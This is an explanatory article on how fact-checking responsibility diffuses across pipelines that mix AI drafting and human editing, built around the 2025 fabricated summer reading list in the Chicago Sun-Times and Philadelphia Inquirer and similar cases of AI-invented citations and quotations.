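# Diffusion of verification responsibility in pipelines that mix AI and human work

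## What does it mean to verify a text that passes through many hands?

When several people handle a text in turn, each may leave the fact-checking to someone else, so the text can reach readers unchecked. Diffusion of verification responsibility is a name for this failure. It is older than artificial intelligence, but language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have made it easier to fall into. They produce smooth drafts in seconds that can contain *fabrications*, which are books, quotations, people or references that do not exist. The word also covers inventions by people.

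### A simple pipeline

A *pipeline* is the sequence of people, firms and systems that a text passes through before it reaches readers. Each one is a *stage*. For example, a *syndicator*, a company that sells the same finished material to many publishers, hires a freelance contractor to produce a page of reading tips for newspapers' summer supplements. The contractor asks a language model for a draft, tidies it and submits it. The syndicator lays out the page and sells it to newspapers, which print it under their own names. The *generator* is the stage that produces the first draft, in this case the model together with the contractor operating it.

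| Stage | Receives | Adds | Source of income | Passes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | A prompt | Fluent wording, specific detail | Subscriptions or usage fees, which go to the developer | A draft |
| Contractor | An assignment, then the draft | Choice of items, light editing, a byline | A fee for filing copy on time | Clean copy |
| Syndicator | Copy from many contractors | Headlines, layout | Licence fees from many publishers | Pages ready to print |
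| Publisher | Finished pages | Its name and its distribution | Subscriptions and advertising | The newspaper |
| Reader | The newspaper | Nothing | None; the reader pays | Perhaps a tip to a friend |

Some contracts pay for checking, but in this simplified version nobody's income depends on whether a recommended book exists, at least until someone notices that it doesn't. The publisher then probably has the most to lose, because its name is on the page, and it is also the stage furthest from whoever wrote the sentence.

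A *handoff* is the point where one stage passes the text to the next. The sender may or may not say what they checked. The pipeline may also start earlier than its members think. For *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) ran an AI detector over 186,000 newspaper articles. The detector classified one local article as human-written, but the article contained a quotation that looked AI-generated, which someone had probably supplied to the reporter in that form. A reporter in that position doesn't know that the pipeline includes an earlier AI stage.

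### Four things an editor might do to one sentence

Suppose the contractor's page contains this sentence, made up for this example: "For a long weekend, the historian Piet Maes recommends Joan Tarrant's 2019 book *The Herring Clerks*: 'It reads like a thriller, and its all true.'"

A copy editor puts the missing apostrophe into "its" and checks that Tarrant is spelled the same way further down the page. Editors Canada's *Definitions of editorial skills* lists copy editing separately from fact checking. Copy editing includes querying information that somebody should check, while fact checking means consulting the writer's original sources or other authoritative ones. By these definitions, a copy editor could write "does this book exist?" in the margin and have done the job. ACES, in *fact checking tips for all types of editing*, tells editors to expect at least some fact-checking in a traditional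 copy edit, but warns that a freelance contract may exclude it or an office may expect someone else to do it. A syndicator that pays for a copy edit may therefore believe that this includes a fact check the editor never agreed to make.

*Plausibility reading* means judging a text by whether it sounds right, without consulting outside evidence. The reader asks, for example, whether a historian would say this, or whether a book about the fish trade would have this sort of title. The sentence about Maes easily passes this kind of check.

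Approval is a decision that the text may go ahead. In the workflow described by the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN), the fact-checker reports which changes seem necessary and why, and the story editors decide which to make. An editor's signature therefore shows that someone with authority approved the text, but not what that person checked it against. A pass from software can be just as ambiguous. *Beyond Prompt-to-App* (Kadir, Liow and colleagues, 2026) traces six attempts to build classroom apps with an AI system that plans, generates and checks in separate steps. Two drafts met the threshold for package structure and security even though the system's own analysis step had recorded reservations, and it remained unclear whether either draft matched what its author had asked for. Six attempts cannot show how common this is, but they show that a "pass" may cover much less than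 the next person assumes.

*Verification* means comparing a claim with evidence outside the text, such as a source, a record or the person quoted. Silverman, in *Verification and Fact Checking*, treats it as the general discipline and fact checking as one journalistic application of it. To verify the sample sentence, somebody has to check each of its claims separately. A library catalogue can show whether *The Herring Clerks* exists, who wrote it and when. A university's staff page may show that there is a historian called Piet Maes. To establish whether Maes said those words about that book, somebody has to ask Maes or find a recording or an earlier publication. They also have to check that the details belong together, because the sentence would still be false if Joan Tarrant were real but had written only other books.

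### Why a fluent draft gets through

Errors in machine-made fabrications often lie in how the parts are combined. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) catalogues false citations in which each element looks correct by itself. Some pair a plausible journal or conference with a title it never published, and others combine surnames from the right field into an author list that belongs to no paper.

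*Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. The researchers gave the models 69 biomedical passages, each with one reference removed, and asked for the missing reference. Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% named a paper that the researchers could not find in any of four indexes. For the five models first released in 2026, the share was 35.3%. Of the references that led to a real paper, 97.1% had the right journal but only 51.7% had the right author list. The wrong lists typically combined a correct first author with invented coauthors. A checker who looked up only the title would have missed these errors. The models worked without web search and were told to supply every bibliographic field, so rates in ordinary use may well differ.

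Why should the wording be so much better than the facts? Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace the difference to what a model can learn from its training text. Spelling follows patterns that recur over and over. A stranger's birthday follows no pattern, so a model that has not seen it can only guess. They make the point exact by using the model as a judge of statements. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors. Mix valid statements and random errors half and half, and count a statement as valid if the model assigns it a probability above 1/|E|. If this judge misclassifies statements at the rate err_IIV (for "Is-It-Valid"), then the rate err at which the model itself generates errors obeys

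err ≥ 2 · err_IIV − |V|/|E| − δ

Here δ measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are, and it tends to be small after the first phase of training. The ratio |V|/|E| is also small when there are many ways to be wrong, as with a birthday, which has one right date and 364 wrong ones. So if nothing distinguishes true statements from false ones, the judge does little better than chance and the model must often err. A related result is that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a model that has just finished the first phase of training should give false answers on at least 20% of birthday facts.

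Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right scores p on average, so developers who optimise for such tests end up rewarding guesses. Who recommended which book, and in what words, is the same kind of fact as a person's birthday.

An editor cannot count on noticing which copy needs closer checking. Across 2,318 judgments in *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), participants could not distinguish machine-written news from human writing, though this result concerns authorship, not truth. Readers also do not seem to detect errors unconsciously. *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents* (2026) recorded electrical brain activity in 27 people as they read machine-generated text. Their responses to false words differed from their responses to other words only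 when they had correctly recognised the error.

An interview in Reisjå and Løvlie (2026), *The GenAI Catch-22*, describes a case of plausibility reading. A student intern at the Norwegian broadcaster TV2 had used AI tools to build a quiz that matched voters with parties before the 2025 election. The intern asked follow-up questions whenever something looked wrong, but not consistently when it didn't, and four or five errors ended up in the quiz. A journalist who covered economics did spot a politically loaded term in one question. Plausibility reading can therefore catch problems when the reader knows the field, but it isn't reliable even then. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) examines 100 fabricated citations in 53 papers that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, accepted in 2025, each after review by three to five experts. Reviewers' main job is to judge the research, however,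 and the count leaves out rejected papers, so it can't be used to estimate what share of fabrications reviewers catch.

### Diffusion of responsibility, and what it is not

All this would matter less if some stage reliably looked the book up. *Diffusion of responsibility* means that each member of a group feels less duty to act when others could act too. In the classic experiment, the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané staged a distress call. According to Ethics Unwrapped's *Diffusion of Responsibility*, 85% of people who thought they alone had heard the call went to help, but the share was lower among those who believed others had heard it too.

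In the pipeline, the contractor assumes that the syndicator has editors. The syndicator assumes that the contractor did some research and that publishers read what they print. The publisher assumes that pages sold as finished need no more work. Each assumption is fairly reasonable on its own, but together they allowed a summer reading list full of invented titles to get into two newspapers.

*Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) defines the term formally. An agent is responsible for an outcome if, at some point beforehand, the agent had a strategy that would have prevented it whatever the others did. A procedure allows diffusion if two or more agents can be responsible for the same outcome. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) gives the example of two factories on a river whose fish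 die only if both pollute. If the fish die, both factories are responsible, because either could have prevented it by not polluting.

The pipeline has the same structure. The invented book gets into print only if the contractor, the syndicator and the publisher all fail to look up the title and cut it, so any one of them could have kept it out. In this sense, each bears full responsibility rather than a third of it.

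The formal definition is about powers, and the psychological one is about whether people feel bound to use them. Overlapping powers are not a defect in themselves, and Mohsen and Naumov (2026), in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, propose building them in. Their "peer k-oversight" requires that at least k agents be responsible for every harmful outcome, so k = 2 gives the group a defence against one faulty or rogue member. Removing the overlap also has a drawback. Naumov and Tao prove that if agents act in turn, each knowing what the earlier ones did, a procedure free of diffusion must at some point leave the whole decision to a single agent. The proof does not cover a pipeline with silent handoffs, because the publisher cannot see whether the contractor checked anything.

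From outside, diffusion can look just like one person's carelessness. If the other stages were removed, a careless contractor still wouldn't look up the book, but a contractor who had been leaving that to the syndicator would. The same person can be careless and also rely on the syndicator, and a single incident seldom gives enough evidence to tell the two apart.

Deliberate deception requires somebody who knows that the text is false or unchecked and leads others to believe otherwise. A contractor who writes "all titles confirmed" without opening a catalogue has deceived the syndicator. If the contractor instead files the unchecked copy without comment, the syndicator may form the same false belief, but the contractor arguably hasn't deceived anyone. A fabrication in the text doesn't prove deliberate deception, because a model can produce one without anybody intending it.

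A *responsibility gap* is a bad outcome that no single agent could have prevented. Jiang and Naumov's example is a prisoner on death row in a state where the clemency board and the governor must both support clemency. If both refuse, the prisoner dies, and neither could have guaranteed a different result alone. Publishing has no such gap wherever a stage is free to cut what it cannot confirm. Even if only the contractor has the interview notes and only the publisher would think of asking for them, a publisher that cannot reach Piet Maes can still drop the quotation. This formal test is severe, because it depends only on what a stage could have done, not on whether the stage had any reason to do it.

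Two other terms describe how people who do check may check badly. *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) defines *social loafing* as putting less effort into a task when working in a team than when working alone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes *automation bias* as the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. An editor can be subject to both and also feel that checking is someone else's job.

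### What a stage needs to know

To make good use of an hour with the contractor's page, an editor at the syndicator needs to know what somebody has already checked, what nobody has checked, and who will check next.

"Already checked" is of little use without the evidence behind it. A note that the books are fine could mean that someone searched a library catalogue, or that they asked the model that wrote the list again. Reisjå and Løvlie interviewed a journalist at the newspaper *Dagbladet* who knew that colleagues had gone over his election quiz but did not know whether they had used AI, so the same tool might have helped to write the quiz and then to approve it.

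An editor who knows what nobody has checked knows where to start. With a note as short as "Maes quotation unconfirmed", the editor can phone to confirm the quotation instead of rechecking the spelling.

If Maes doesn't answer, what the editor should do depends on who checks the text next. A flag in the margin may be enough if the publisher has a research desk. But if the publisher prints the pages as they arrive, the syndicator is the last stage that can stop the quotation, so the editor should cut it. On the question of who checks next, managers in the Norwegian newsrooms tended to say they trusted their journalists' critical instincts, which doesn't assign the check to anyone in particular.

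A *verification record*, a note that travels with the text and lists which claims were checked, by whom and against what, could carry much of this information. But it could also do harm, because an editor who sees a long list of completed checks may decide to stop looking. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) reports an image-search experiment in which second inspectors who could see the first inspector's marks spent less time searching.

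## How did a list of nonexistent books reach two newspapers?

In May 2025, The Philadelphia Inquirer and the Chicago Sun-Times printed a summer reading list in which ten of the fifteen books did not exist. It appeared in "Heat Index: Your Guide to the Best of Summer", a supplement that both papers had licensed from King Features, a syndicator owned by the publisher Hearst. Marco Buscaglia, a freelance writer in Chicago, had taken the list from a chatbot. Most of the people involved explained themselves publicly within two weeks, so for most stages it is known what each person thought the others had checked.

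### What the supplement contained

The supplement filled 64 pages in Chicago and 56 in Philadelphia. Much of it was advice that was hard to get badly wrong, such as tips on flying a kite and running a lemonade stand (Beres and Warzel, 2025, *At Least Two Newspapers Syndicated AI Garbage*). The reading list, however, made claims that anyone could check against a library catalogue. It credited Andy Weir with *The Last Algorithm*, a thriller about an AI system that becomes conscious, and Min Jin Lee with *Nightshade Market*, but neither book exists. The list also credited some books to the wrong authors, according to 404 Media's *Chicago Sun-Times Prints AI-Generated Summer Reading List With Books That Don't Exist*.

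The five real books came last, and CBS News noted that none was new. The first of them, Françoise Sagan's *Bonjour Tristesse* (1954), was the 11th entry, according to Axios' *Sun-Times fallout* (2025). Looking up any of the first ten titles along with its author would have exposed the list.

Other articles attributed quotations to experts who did not exist or had not said them. The coverage of hammocks alone had at least three such quotations. One was attributed to "Dr. Jennifer Campos", supposedly a professor of leisure studies at the University of Colorado. *Sun-Times in AI flap (Updated x2)* (Miller, 2025) reproduces at length a 404 Media report that found no trace of Campos in the journal the article cited. The only person of that name on the university's website was a graduate who works in advertising. Another quotation was attributed to a magazine interview with Brianna Madia, a real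 author, but nobody could find the interview.

The third was from Mark Ellison, whom the supplement described as a coordinator at Great Smoky Mountains National Park. Ellison is real and works in that region, but for a company he founded. He told Beres and Warzel that he had never worked for the park service or communicated with Buscaglia. He had once written about hammocks for North Carolina's tourism board, and guessed that this was how his name had come up. The supplement also included a food anthropologist wrongly described as working at Cornell and a nutritionist, Sophia Chen, who Defector (2025) concluded appears not to exist.

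### From the chatbot to the doorstep

Buscaglia started on the supplement in February, with a deadline in March. He was not writing for any particular city and did not know which newspapers would run his work, according to IBJ's *Major newspapers ran summer reading list with book titles made up*, a republished Washington Post report. For the book list, he considered looking at the book-rating site Goodreads or phoning local bookshops, but asked a chatbot instead. He told Beres and Warzel that he had used ChatGPT, but told the Post it could have been ChatGPT or Claude.

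The chatbot gave Buscaglia titles, authors and confidently worded plot summaries. He has said that he usually checks such material but did not this time, which suggests that he had no real view about whether the books existed. He did believe that the quotation from Ellison was sound, because he normally traces quotations to a magazine or website and wrongly thought he had done so with this one.

Buscaglia gave King Features clean copy and did not mention AI. King Features forbids its freelancers to create content with AI, so it presumably believed that a person had written the articles. It is unknown whether it also believed that somebody had checked them. The ban was no substitute for a fact check, because writers can also invent experts without AI. Buscaglia said that he submitted his first draft and that King Features accepted it, apparently without substantive changes. In a Facebook post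 that PEN America quotes, he wrote that "the story ran as is". Bauder (2025), in *Newspaper fires writer who used AI to create a summer reading list*, could not establish who at King Features was responsible for editing him, and the syndicator's chief executive later declined to comment. An editor there may have read the pages for plausibility.

King Features then passed finished pages to the newspapers, and the Inquirer printed them on Thursday, 15 May. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A syndicated supplement published in The Inquirer had AI-generated content* reports that the paper's newsroom had no part in editing or producing the section, although the paper's name was on the cover. The publisher, Lisa Hughes, said that the Inquirer had used King Features for comics, puzzles and other material for more than 40 years. Hughes did not offer this as a reason for leaving the pages unread, but the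 paper gave nothing closer to one. It is a weak reason because comics contain hardly any facts, so supplying them on time for decades shows that a company is dependable but very little about whether it checks facts.

The Sun-Times printed the section on Sunday, 18 May, and its owner was more forthcoming. Victor Lim, a vice president at Chicago Public Media, the nonprofit that owns the paper, told 404 Media that nobody at the company had reviewed the section, and that it had not reviewed such inserts from King Features in the past either (*Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times Was Made by Magazine*). Lim explained that because the supplier was part of a newspaper business, the company had "falsely made the assumption there would be an editorial process". So the Sun-Times believed that someone else had checked the section because of the kind of company that supplied it,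 and nobody seems to have asked King Features what its process was.

On 29 May Melissa Bell, the chief executive of Chicago Public Media, published a letter of apology explaining that the circulation department, which sells and delivers the paper, had worked with King Features to choose the section. Mariotti (2025), in *WHY DID NO ONE AT THE CHICAGO SUN-TIMES READ A FAKE, AI-CREATED*, quotes her account that the department trusted that King Features matched the company's own editorial rigour. It put the pages under a Sun-Times banner and delivered them without sending them to an editor. Mariotti, a former columnist at the paper, objects that editors should have been asking for the pages rather than waiting to receive them. The newsroom's union, however, said its members hadn't known about the section, in which case they couldn't have asked for it.

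Bell also had a part in this. When she took over in September 2024, staff asked her whether the special editions should continue. According to Telander's *What the Sun-Times' AI blunder says about the future of journalism*, she approved them quickly, without investigating deeply, and her reasoning was "Let's not sacrifice any revenue."

The last handoff was to subscribers. Newspapers usually label licensed material, Axios notes, but the Chicago cover named only the Sun-Times. Readers would naturally have assumed that the newsroom produced the section.

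At least six weeks passed between Buscaglia's deadline and the first printing, enough time for somebody to look up fifteen books.

### Who found the error

The first person known to have raised the alarm in public was a reader. Around dinnertime on Monday, 19 May, a book blogger and podcaster who goes by Tina TBR posted a photograph of the list and pointed out that many of the titles were fake. Ragan's *Chicago Sun-Times learns artificial intelligence the hard way* reconstructs what followed, in Chicago time:

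| Tuesday, 20 May | Event |
|---|---|
| 6:04 a.m. | One of Tina TBR's followers posts the photograph to Bluesky, a social network, where it spreads quickly |
| 8:44 a.m. | An executive emails Bell that some of the guide was "potentially made up" |
| 9:19 a.m. | The Sun-Times posts that it is looking into the matter |
| 10:46 a.m. | 404 Media publishes its story, with Buscaglia's admission |

Bell first thought the photograph was an AI-generated joke. Kelly Jensen, a Book Riot editor and former librarian, considered the same possibility but checked it. Xataka On's *The Chicago Sun-Times Published a Summer Reading List* reports that she confirmed the page was real using a library database of Chicago newspapers. This verification came after publication, from someone outside both newspapers.

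Tina TBR's post pointing out the error came a day after the Chicago edition but four days after the Philadelphia one, and no complaint from Philadelphia seems to have reached the press in between. Belshaw's *It's so emblematic of the moment we're in* quotes the writer Dan Sinker, who took the delay as a sign that readers didn't care any more than the people who made the section. That may be too harsh. A commenter under Miller's post recalled thinking on the Sunday night that the prose sounded like AI, then wondering whether they could tell the difference. People can suspect a text and still say nothing, particularly if they assume that a newspaper has already checked it.

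Checking took little effort once people tried it. An email to Ellison settled whether the Ellison quotation was real, and a question to Cornell's press office did the same for the anthropologist. The blogger aphyr, a Sun-Times subscriber, wrote to the paper to question several experts it had quoted, and had no more access to them than any editor would have had.

### Who took the blame, and what changed

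Buscaglia took full responsibility, calling the list a stupid error and saying the fault was "100 percent" his. King Features agreed, stressing in its statement that he had used AI without disclosing it, and stopped working with him. The company told the Inquirer that a "handful" of publications had used the supplement, but according to Bauder's report, it named only two.

The Inquirer's editor, Gabriel Escobar, called the use of AI a serious breach of the paper's own policies. It is hard to see how those policies could have bound a freelancer who did not know that the Inquirer would print his work. The Sun-Times first stressed that its newsroom had neither created nor approved the section. Its union said much the same, and added a concern about its members' jurisdiction over the paper's work. By the same evening Bell had conceded that the paper should have told readers where the section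 came from. Her letter nine days later went further and listed five human mistakes, her own approval among them. People had submitted, distributed and printed the stories, she wrote, and AI had done none of those things. (The letter itself needed a correction, because it got wrong which comics the Sun-Times buys from King Features.)

Both papers withdrew the section from their digital editions. The Inquirer said it was looking at ways to improve the vetting of supplements. The Sun-Times waived the charge to subscribers and adopted three rules for licensed material: the paper must state clearly where it comes from, must not present it as the newsroom's work, and must have a new Standards team review it with newsroom editors. The first two rules would have labelled the section more honestly but left *Nightshade Market* in it. Only the review could have removed the title, and only if the reviewers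 looked things up. King Features pointed to its existing AI policy. Dismissing one freelancer removes one source of fabrications but doesn't make anyone responsible for catching the next freelancer's.

### One writer's lapse, or no one whose job it was to check?

Buscaglia's own account has considerable merit. He broke his client's rule, hid this by saying nothing, and skipped a step he knew was necessary. Without these failures, there would have been no scandal. Zorn (2025), in *Artificial Ignorance*, thinks somebody should have quickly checked the supplement, but adds that editors short of time have to trust freelancers at some point.

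But the lapse went beyond the book list. Invented experts appeared in several articles, and Buscaglia acknowledged that he had used AI for other pieces and couldn't guarantee he had fully checked those either. An editor who sampled a few claims from different pages would have had a fair chance of finding a false one. Zorn's defence also applies to an editor who reads copy and decides to trust it, but no editor at the Sun-Times received the copy. Buscaglia's failure explains how the false books got into the supplement, but not how they got past three organisations that each had their name or business at stake.

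The Sun-Times case is probably an example of diffusion of responsibility, since both Lim and Bell described a belief that King Features had done the checking. That explanation may be self-serving, because trusting a supplier sounds better afterwards than never having thought about checking, and Bell's account of her own approval mentions revenue but no belief about checking. Lim's admission that the company had never reviewed these inserts is more convincing because it is embarrassing. Buscaglia's case looks different, because nothing he told reporters suggests that he was counting on King Features to catch his mistakes. He seems to have been tired and to have had too much to write. He did his freelance work late at night after a day job at AT&T, and told Beres and Warzel that he could not write 48 stories himself. The evidence is too thin to say whether diffusion of responsibility occurred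 at King Features or the Inquirer.

Many commentators blamed cost-cutting. Beres and Warzel see the supplement as the product of a hollowed-out local press. Buscaglia told them he had seen freelance rates as low as $15 for 500 words, though he did not say that King Features paid so little. Telander, who had just left the Sun-Times, points to the departure of almost one in five employees in spring 2025. That explanation does not quite fit, because the arrangement with King Features predated Bell's tenure and Lim said the paper had not reviewed these sections before, so the departures cannot have removed that check. Cost-cutting more plausibly explains why the Sun-Times was buying such sections at all, even though its own staff had produced summer guides for years.

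The Sun-Times also sold the supplement. Zorn found in the fine print that the paper charged print subscribers at least $3 extra for each of up to eleven "premium editions" a year. Ragan puts its paid Sunday circulation at 51,000. If every copy had gone to a subscriber paying the minimum, a single edition would have brought in about $153,000 before costs. The true figure is uncertain, since some people buy single copies and others opt out of the charge. Checking all 64 pages properly might have taken an editor several days, a real expense for a struggling newspaper, but looking up the fifteen books on the list that caused the scandal would have taken perhaps half an hour. The circulation department, which was responsible for the revenue, never sent the pages to the newsroom, which had the people who knew how to check them.

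| Stage | What it assumed | What it is known to have checked |
|---|---|---|
| Buscaglia | That he had sourced his quotations as usual; no clear belief about the books | Nothing on the book list; uncertain for other articles |
| King Features | That its freelancer had obeyed the ban on AI | Nothing; Buscaglia says his draft went through without substantive changes |
| The Inquirer | Not stated; it had used the syndicator for over 40 years | Nothing; the newsroom was not involved |
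| Sun-Times circulation department | That King Features had an editorial process as rigorous as the paper's own | Nothing; it sent no pages to editors |
| Sun-Times newsroom | Nothing; its union says members did not know of the section | Nothing before publication |
| Readers | Probably that the newspaper on the cover stood behind the contents | The book titles, from the evening of 19 May |

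## Is this one accident or a pattern?

The summer reading list fits a pattern. In 2025 and 2026, fabrications also got past two law firms, a consultancy, a book publisher, Wired and The New York Times. AI tools had produced most or all of these fabrications. But the people handling the texts failed in different ways, and only the law firms' case clearly shows one stage relying on research that another stage had not checked.

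| Case | Path of the text | Check that people relied on | What exposed the problem | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief in *Lacey v. State Farm*, 2025 | AI tools, a lawyer at one firm, lawyers at a second firm, the court | The first firm's legal research | The court's special master looked up the cases | Penalty of about $31,000; the brief was worthless to the client |
| Deloitte report for the Australian government, 2025 | AI tool, Deloitte, a government department, the public | Probably Deloitte's internal review | An academic did not recognise a colleague's supposed book | Corrected report, partial refund |
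| Steven Rosenbaum's *The Future of Truth*, 2026 | AI tools, the author, editors and proofreaders, the publisher | Five rounds of editing | A reporter asked for the source of one quotation | Front-page story, cancelled events, new edition |
| Pierre Poilievre quotation, 2026 | AI tool, a reporter, The New York Times | The tool's supposed transcript | A reader searched Poilievre's speeches | Correction after 17 days |
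| "Margaux Blanchard" articles, 2025 | A writer under a false name, editors at six publications | The writer's word about who they were | Payment details; a town that did not exist | Several publications removed the articles |
| "Dr Eleni Nicolaou", 2026 | An invented profile, a service for journalists, more than 30 media appearances | Probably the service's listing | An investigation by a trade publication | The service removed the profile |

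### Nobody opened the source

Of the six, the *Lacey* brief most resembles diffusion of responsibility. Two law firms, Ellis George and K&L Gates, represented Jackie Lacey, a former district attorney of Los Angeles, in her suit against the insurer State Farm. A lawyer at Ellis George used AI tools to outline a brief and sent the outline to K&L Gates, whose lawyers worked the material into the text. They did not know that their colleague had used AI, and they did not ask. Michael Wilner, a retired judge and the court-appointed special master for disputes over evidence, found that apparently nobody at either firm had checked the citations before filing.

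About nine of the brief's 27 citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cases did not exist. Wilner wrote in his May 2025 order that the authorities had persuaded or at least intrigued him, so he looked them up to learn more. He told K&L Gates that he could not find two of them. The firm filed a new version without those two but did not properly check the rest, and at least six other AI-generated errors remained.

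Each side could have left the checking to the other. A lawyer who receives an outline from co-counsel may assume that the sender has read the cases in it, while the sender may see it as raw material that whoever writes the brief will check. This is a guess about what the lawyers believed, but it fits what they did.

The Poilievre case involved fewer people. On 14 April 2026 Matina Stevis-Gridneff, Canada bureau chief of The New York Times, quoted Pierre Poilievre, the leader of Canada's Conservatives, as calling politicians who had left his party "turncoats" in a March speech. Poilievre had never said it. Pixel Envy's *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre* notes that the quotation also ran in print, on page A7. According to the newspaper's statement to Cyca (2026), in *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting*,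 the reporter had asked an AI tool to find Poilievre's latest public remarks. The tool returned links to a video of a speech and what looked like quotations transcribed from it, but one of these was the tool's summary of his views. The reporter could have caught the error by watching the video, which was linked in the same results.

The editors' note, which Willison (2026) reproduces, says that the reporter should have checked what the tool returned. It does not mention editors, although the newspaper's policy requires them to review any use of generative AI. Perhaps an editor did read the article and saw nothing odd in a party leader insulting defectors. An editor who did not know about the tool would have had little reason to question a quotation submitted by a bureau chief. Afterwards the Times sent all its freelancers a reminder of its AI rules, which Pugliese reproduces in *NYT just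 sent a memo to all freelancers*. According to the memo, such reminders are periodic, so the timing may be a coincidence, but in any case the error had come from a senior member of staff, not a freelancer.

### Editors worked on the text but missed the false quotations

Rosenbaum's book *The Future of Truth* had more editing than almost any newspaper article gets. The book, about AI's effect on what people believe, came out on 12 May 2026 from an imprint of BenBella Books. In the Fortune essay *I wrote The Future of Truth*, Rosenbaum (2026) describes 15 months of editing, with five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes. Editors and proofreaders asked questions and challenged citations, but the book still contained 26 quotations that did not hold up.

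Rosenbaum says that obvious errors were caught, but some that read cleanly were not. Early on, the AI tools gave him links that led nowhere, false document numbers and quotations with no source, all of which were easy to spot. A quotation that sounded like its supposed speaker and came with a plausible source was much harder to catch. The 4,000 tracked changes are therefore weak evidence of accuracy, because they record how often somebody altered the text, not how many quotations anybody compared with an original.

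The false quotations were also of several kinds, as the Times found when it contacted the people quoted. Its report, which appears in the Miami Herald's *Book on Truth in the Age of AI Contains Quotes Made Up*, gives these examples:

- The technology journalist Kara Swisher never said the words in the book.
- The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett said that two quotations were not in the book of hers that Rosenbaum cited, and that they were scientifically wrong as well.
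- The media scholar Meredith Broussard did say the words, but in a radio interview and not in the book that Rosenbaum named.
- The philosopher Lee McIntyre recognised the first half of a quotation but not the wording of the second half, although he thought the ideas were in keeping with his work.

No single shortcut would have exposed all four. An editor who searched for Broussard's words would have found they were real and might have stopped there. McIntyre might well have said yes if an editor had asked him whether the passage represented his views fairly. To be safe, somebody had to find each quotation in the source the book cited and compare it word for word.

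Rosenbaum, who used AI to refine his language, thinks it changed some genuine quotations during editing. This could explain the McIntyre quotation, which is half real. It explains Barrett's less well, because she objected to the ideas as much as to the wording. If he is even partly right, though, the order of the work matters. If an editor confirms a quotation in the second round and the author then uses a chatbot to smooth the chapter's prose, the quotation may no longer be accurate, even though people will remember that it was checked.

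The author had disclosed his use of AI in the acknowledgments, but it is unclear whether anyone at the publisher checked the book more closely because of this. BenBella did not respond to the Times, so the only detailed account of the editing comes from the author, who has an interest in showing that it was thorough.

Deloitte's report may be a similar case, but less is publicly known about it. Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations paid the firm about A$440,000 to review the department's system for penalising jobseekers who miss their obligations, and published the report in 2025. Christopher Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed a reference to a book by a colleague, Lisa Burton Crawford. Rudge had never heard of the book, and its subject was outside Crawford's field. The report cited other works that did not exist and included an invented quotation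 from a court judgment.

Deloitte issued a corrected version in October 2025 that disclosed the use of a GPT-4o tool, and it agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The reference list shrank from 141 entries to 127. The department said that the report's substance and recommendations had not changed. If so, the false references supported very little, which might also explain why nobody looked them up. Readers at the department were presumably interested in the findings and had no particular reason to check the footnotes, especially in a report from a firm that sells assurance services.

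### Editors took the writer's identity on trust

Tobitt (2025), in *Wired and Business Insider remove ‘AI-written’ freelance articles*, revealed on 21 August 2025 that Wired and Business Insider had removed articles by "Margaux Blanchard", a supposed freelance journalist, as probably fictional. TheWrap's *Publications Including Wired, Business Insider Take Down Apparently Fake Articles* reports that six British and American publications had carried the byline.

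Wired had published a story about couples who marry in online spaces such as the game Minecraft. *How Wired got duped by an AI freelancer* (Roush, 2025) quotes the magazine's own account of an unremarkable edit, in which the writer accepted suggestions and answered notes "promptly and amiably". This shows only that somebody was answering the emails, though an editor can easily take it as a sign of reliability. *Wired says ‘AI-written’ story did not have ‘proper fact-check process’* (Tobitt) reports that Wired also conceded the story had not gone through a proper fact-check, which the magazine would normally expect to give a first-time contributor's work. Wired had a suitable procedure but did not use it, even though it knew less about this writer than about its regular contributors.

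Business Insider had published two personal essays under the same name. A personal essay contains few claims an editor can look up, so the most important fact to confirm is that the author exists and has lived the life described.

The same problem came up repeatedly in 2026. In April the Mississippi Free Press, a nonprofit news site, withdrew a column about the gig economy after finding that its author was not who they claimed to be. In September the Canadian magazine Policy Options (2026) removed an article by a "Daniel Robson" because it could not resolve concerns about the contributor's identity. In the same month Science withdrew a June article on how the heartbeat affects the brain. The byline named Caroline Williams, an established British journalist, but an impostor had used her name and past work. Columbia Journalism Review's *Fake Caroline* (2026) reports that Science's staff and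 the people interviewed for the article had dealt with the writer only by email.

The article in Science was accurate, so a fact-checker could have confirmed every sentence and still passed a text with a false byline. Something similar may be true of the excerpt from Rosenbaum's book that Wired ran and later removed. According to AI Directory, a site that summarises AI news, Wired's fact-checkers confirmed the excerpt's facts and quotations, but the magazine was still concerned about how much of it AI had written. Checking facts and checking authorship are separate jobs, and an organisation can do either one well while nobody does the other.

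### Many outlets relied on the same credentials

"Dr Eleni Nicolaou" was supposedly an art therapist from Cyprus. Waugh (2026), in *Prominent art therapist quoted by Vice, Forbes and others is AI-generated*, found more than 30 recent media appearances under that name, including in Tom's Guide, Glamour, Vice and several Forbes articles. The topics ranged from sunlight to home offices and retirement. Waugh could not verify that Nicolaou existed, and concluded that the profile photograph and much of the advice were probably AI-generated.

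A journalist who looked up Nicolaou would have found profiles on Facebook and LinkedIn, but these all led back to one page on the website of Davincified, a company that sells paint-by-numbers kits. Nicolaou was also listed on Qwoted, a service that connects journalists with experts. Each new article added a search result for the next journalist to find. A long list of quotations in familiar publications looks like independent confirmation, even if nobody at those publications ever asked for proof of a qualification.

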